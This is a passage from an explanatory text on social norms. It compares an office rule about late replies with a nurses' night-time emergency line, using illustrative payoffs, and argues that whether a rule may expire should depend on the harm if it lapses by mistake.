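The poll changes nothing by itself, because the software's sanction alone cancels the value of a free evening. Once the rule expires, the same poll is enough to end the norm without anyone making a sacrifice. Random sampling would not change these numbers directly, but if the software skipped some flags and privately asked colleagues whether they minded the late replies, their answers could provide the evidence for a vote. An ordinary appeal would fail because the flags are accurate.

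Now suppose ten nurses answer a hospital's emergency line at night. Each would gain 3 from a free evening, expects to lose 5 from disapproval but would really lose only 1, and would lose 3 from the machine's sanction. The table is the same as before, but its last row is now a disaster because patients call and nobody answers. The formula includes only the nurses' gains and losses, so any safeguard that merely reduces what people lose by leaving will weaken both norms equally.

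Telling the two cases apart takes information about whom the norm serves. Polling the nurses on whether the line should stay open could provide this, since most would probably say yes even if they would rather be at home. A fairness module could take the patients' interests into account if its programmers had included them. Tracking software and expiry dates provide no such information, so their settings should depend on what happens if a rule lapses by mistake. A ban on salary posts can expire every year, since the worst result is some unwelcome posts until the next vote. The nurses' rule should stay in force until someone with the authority to close the line decides to close it.
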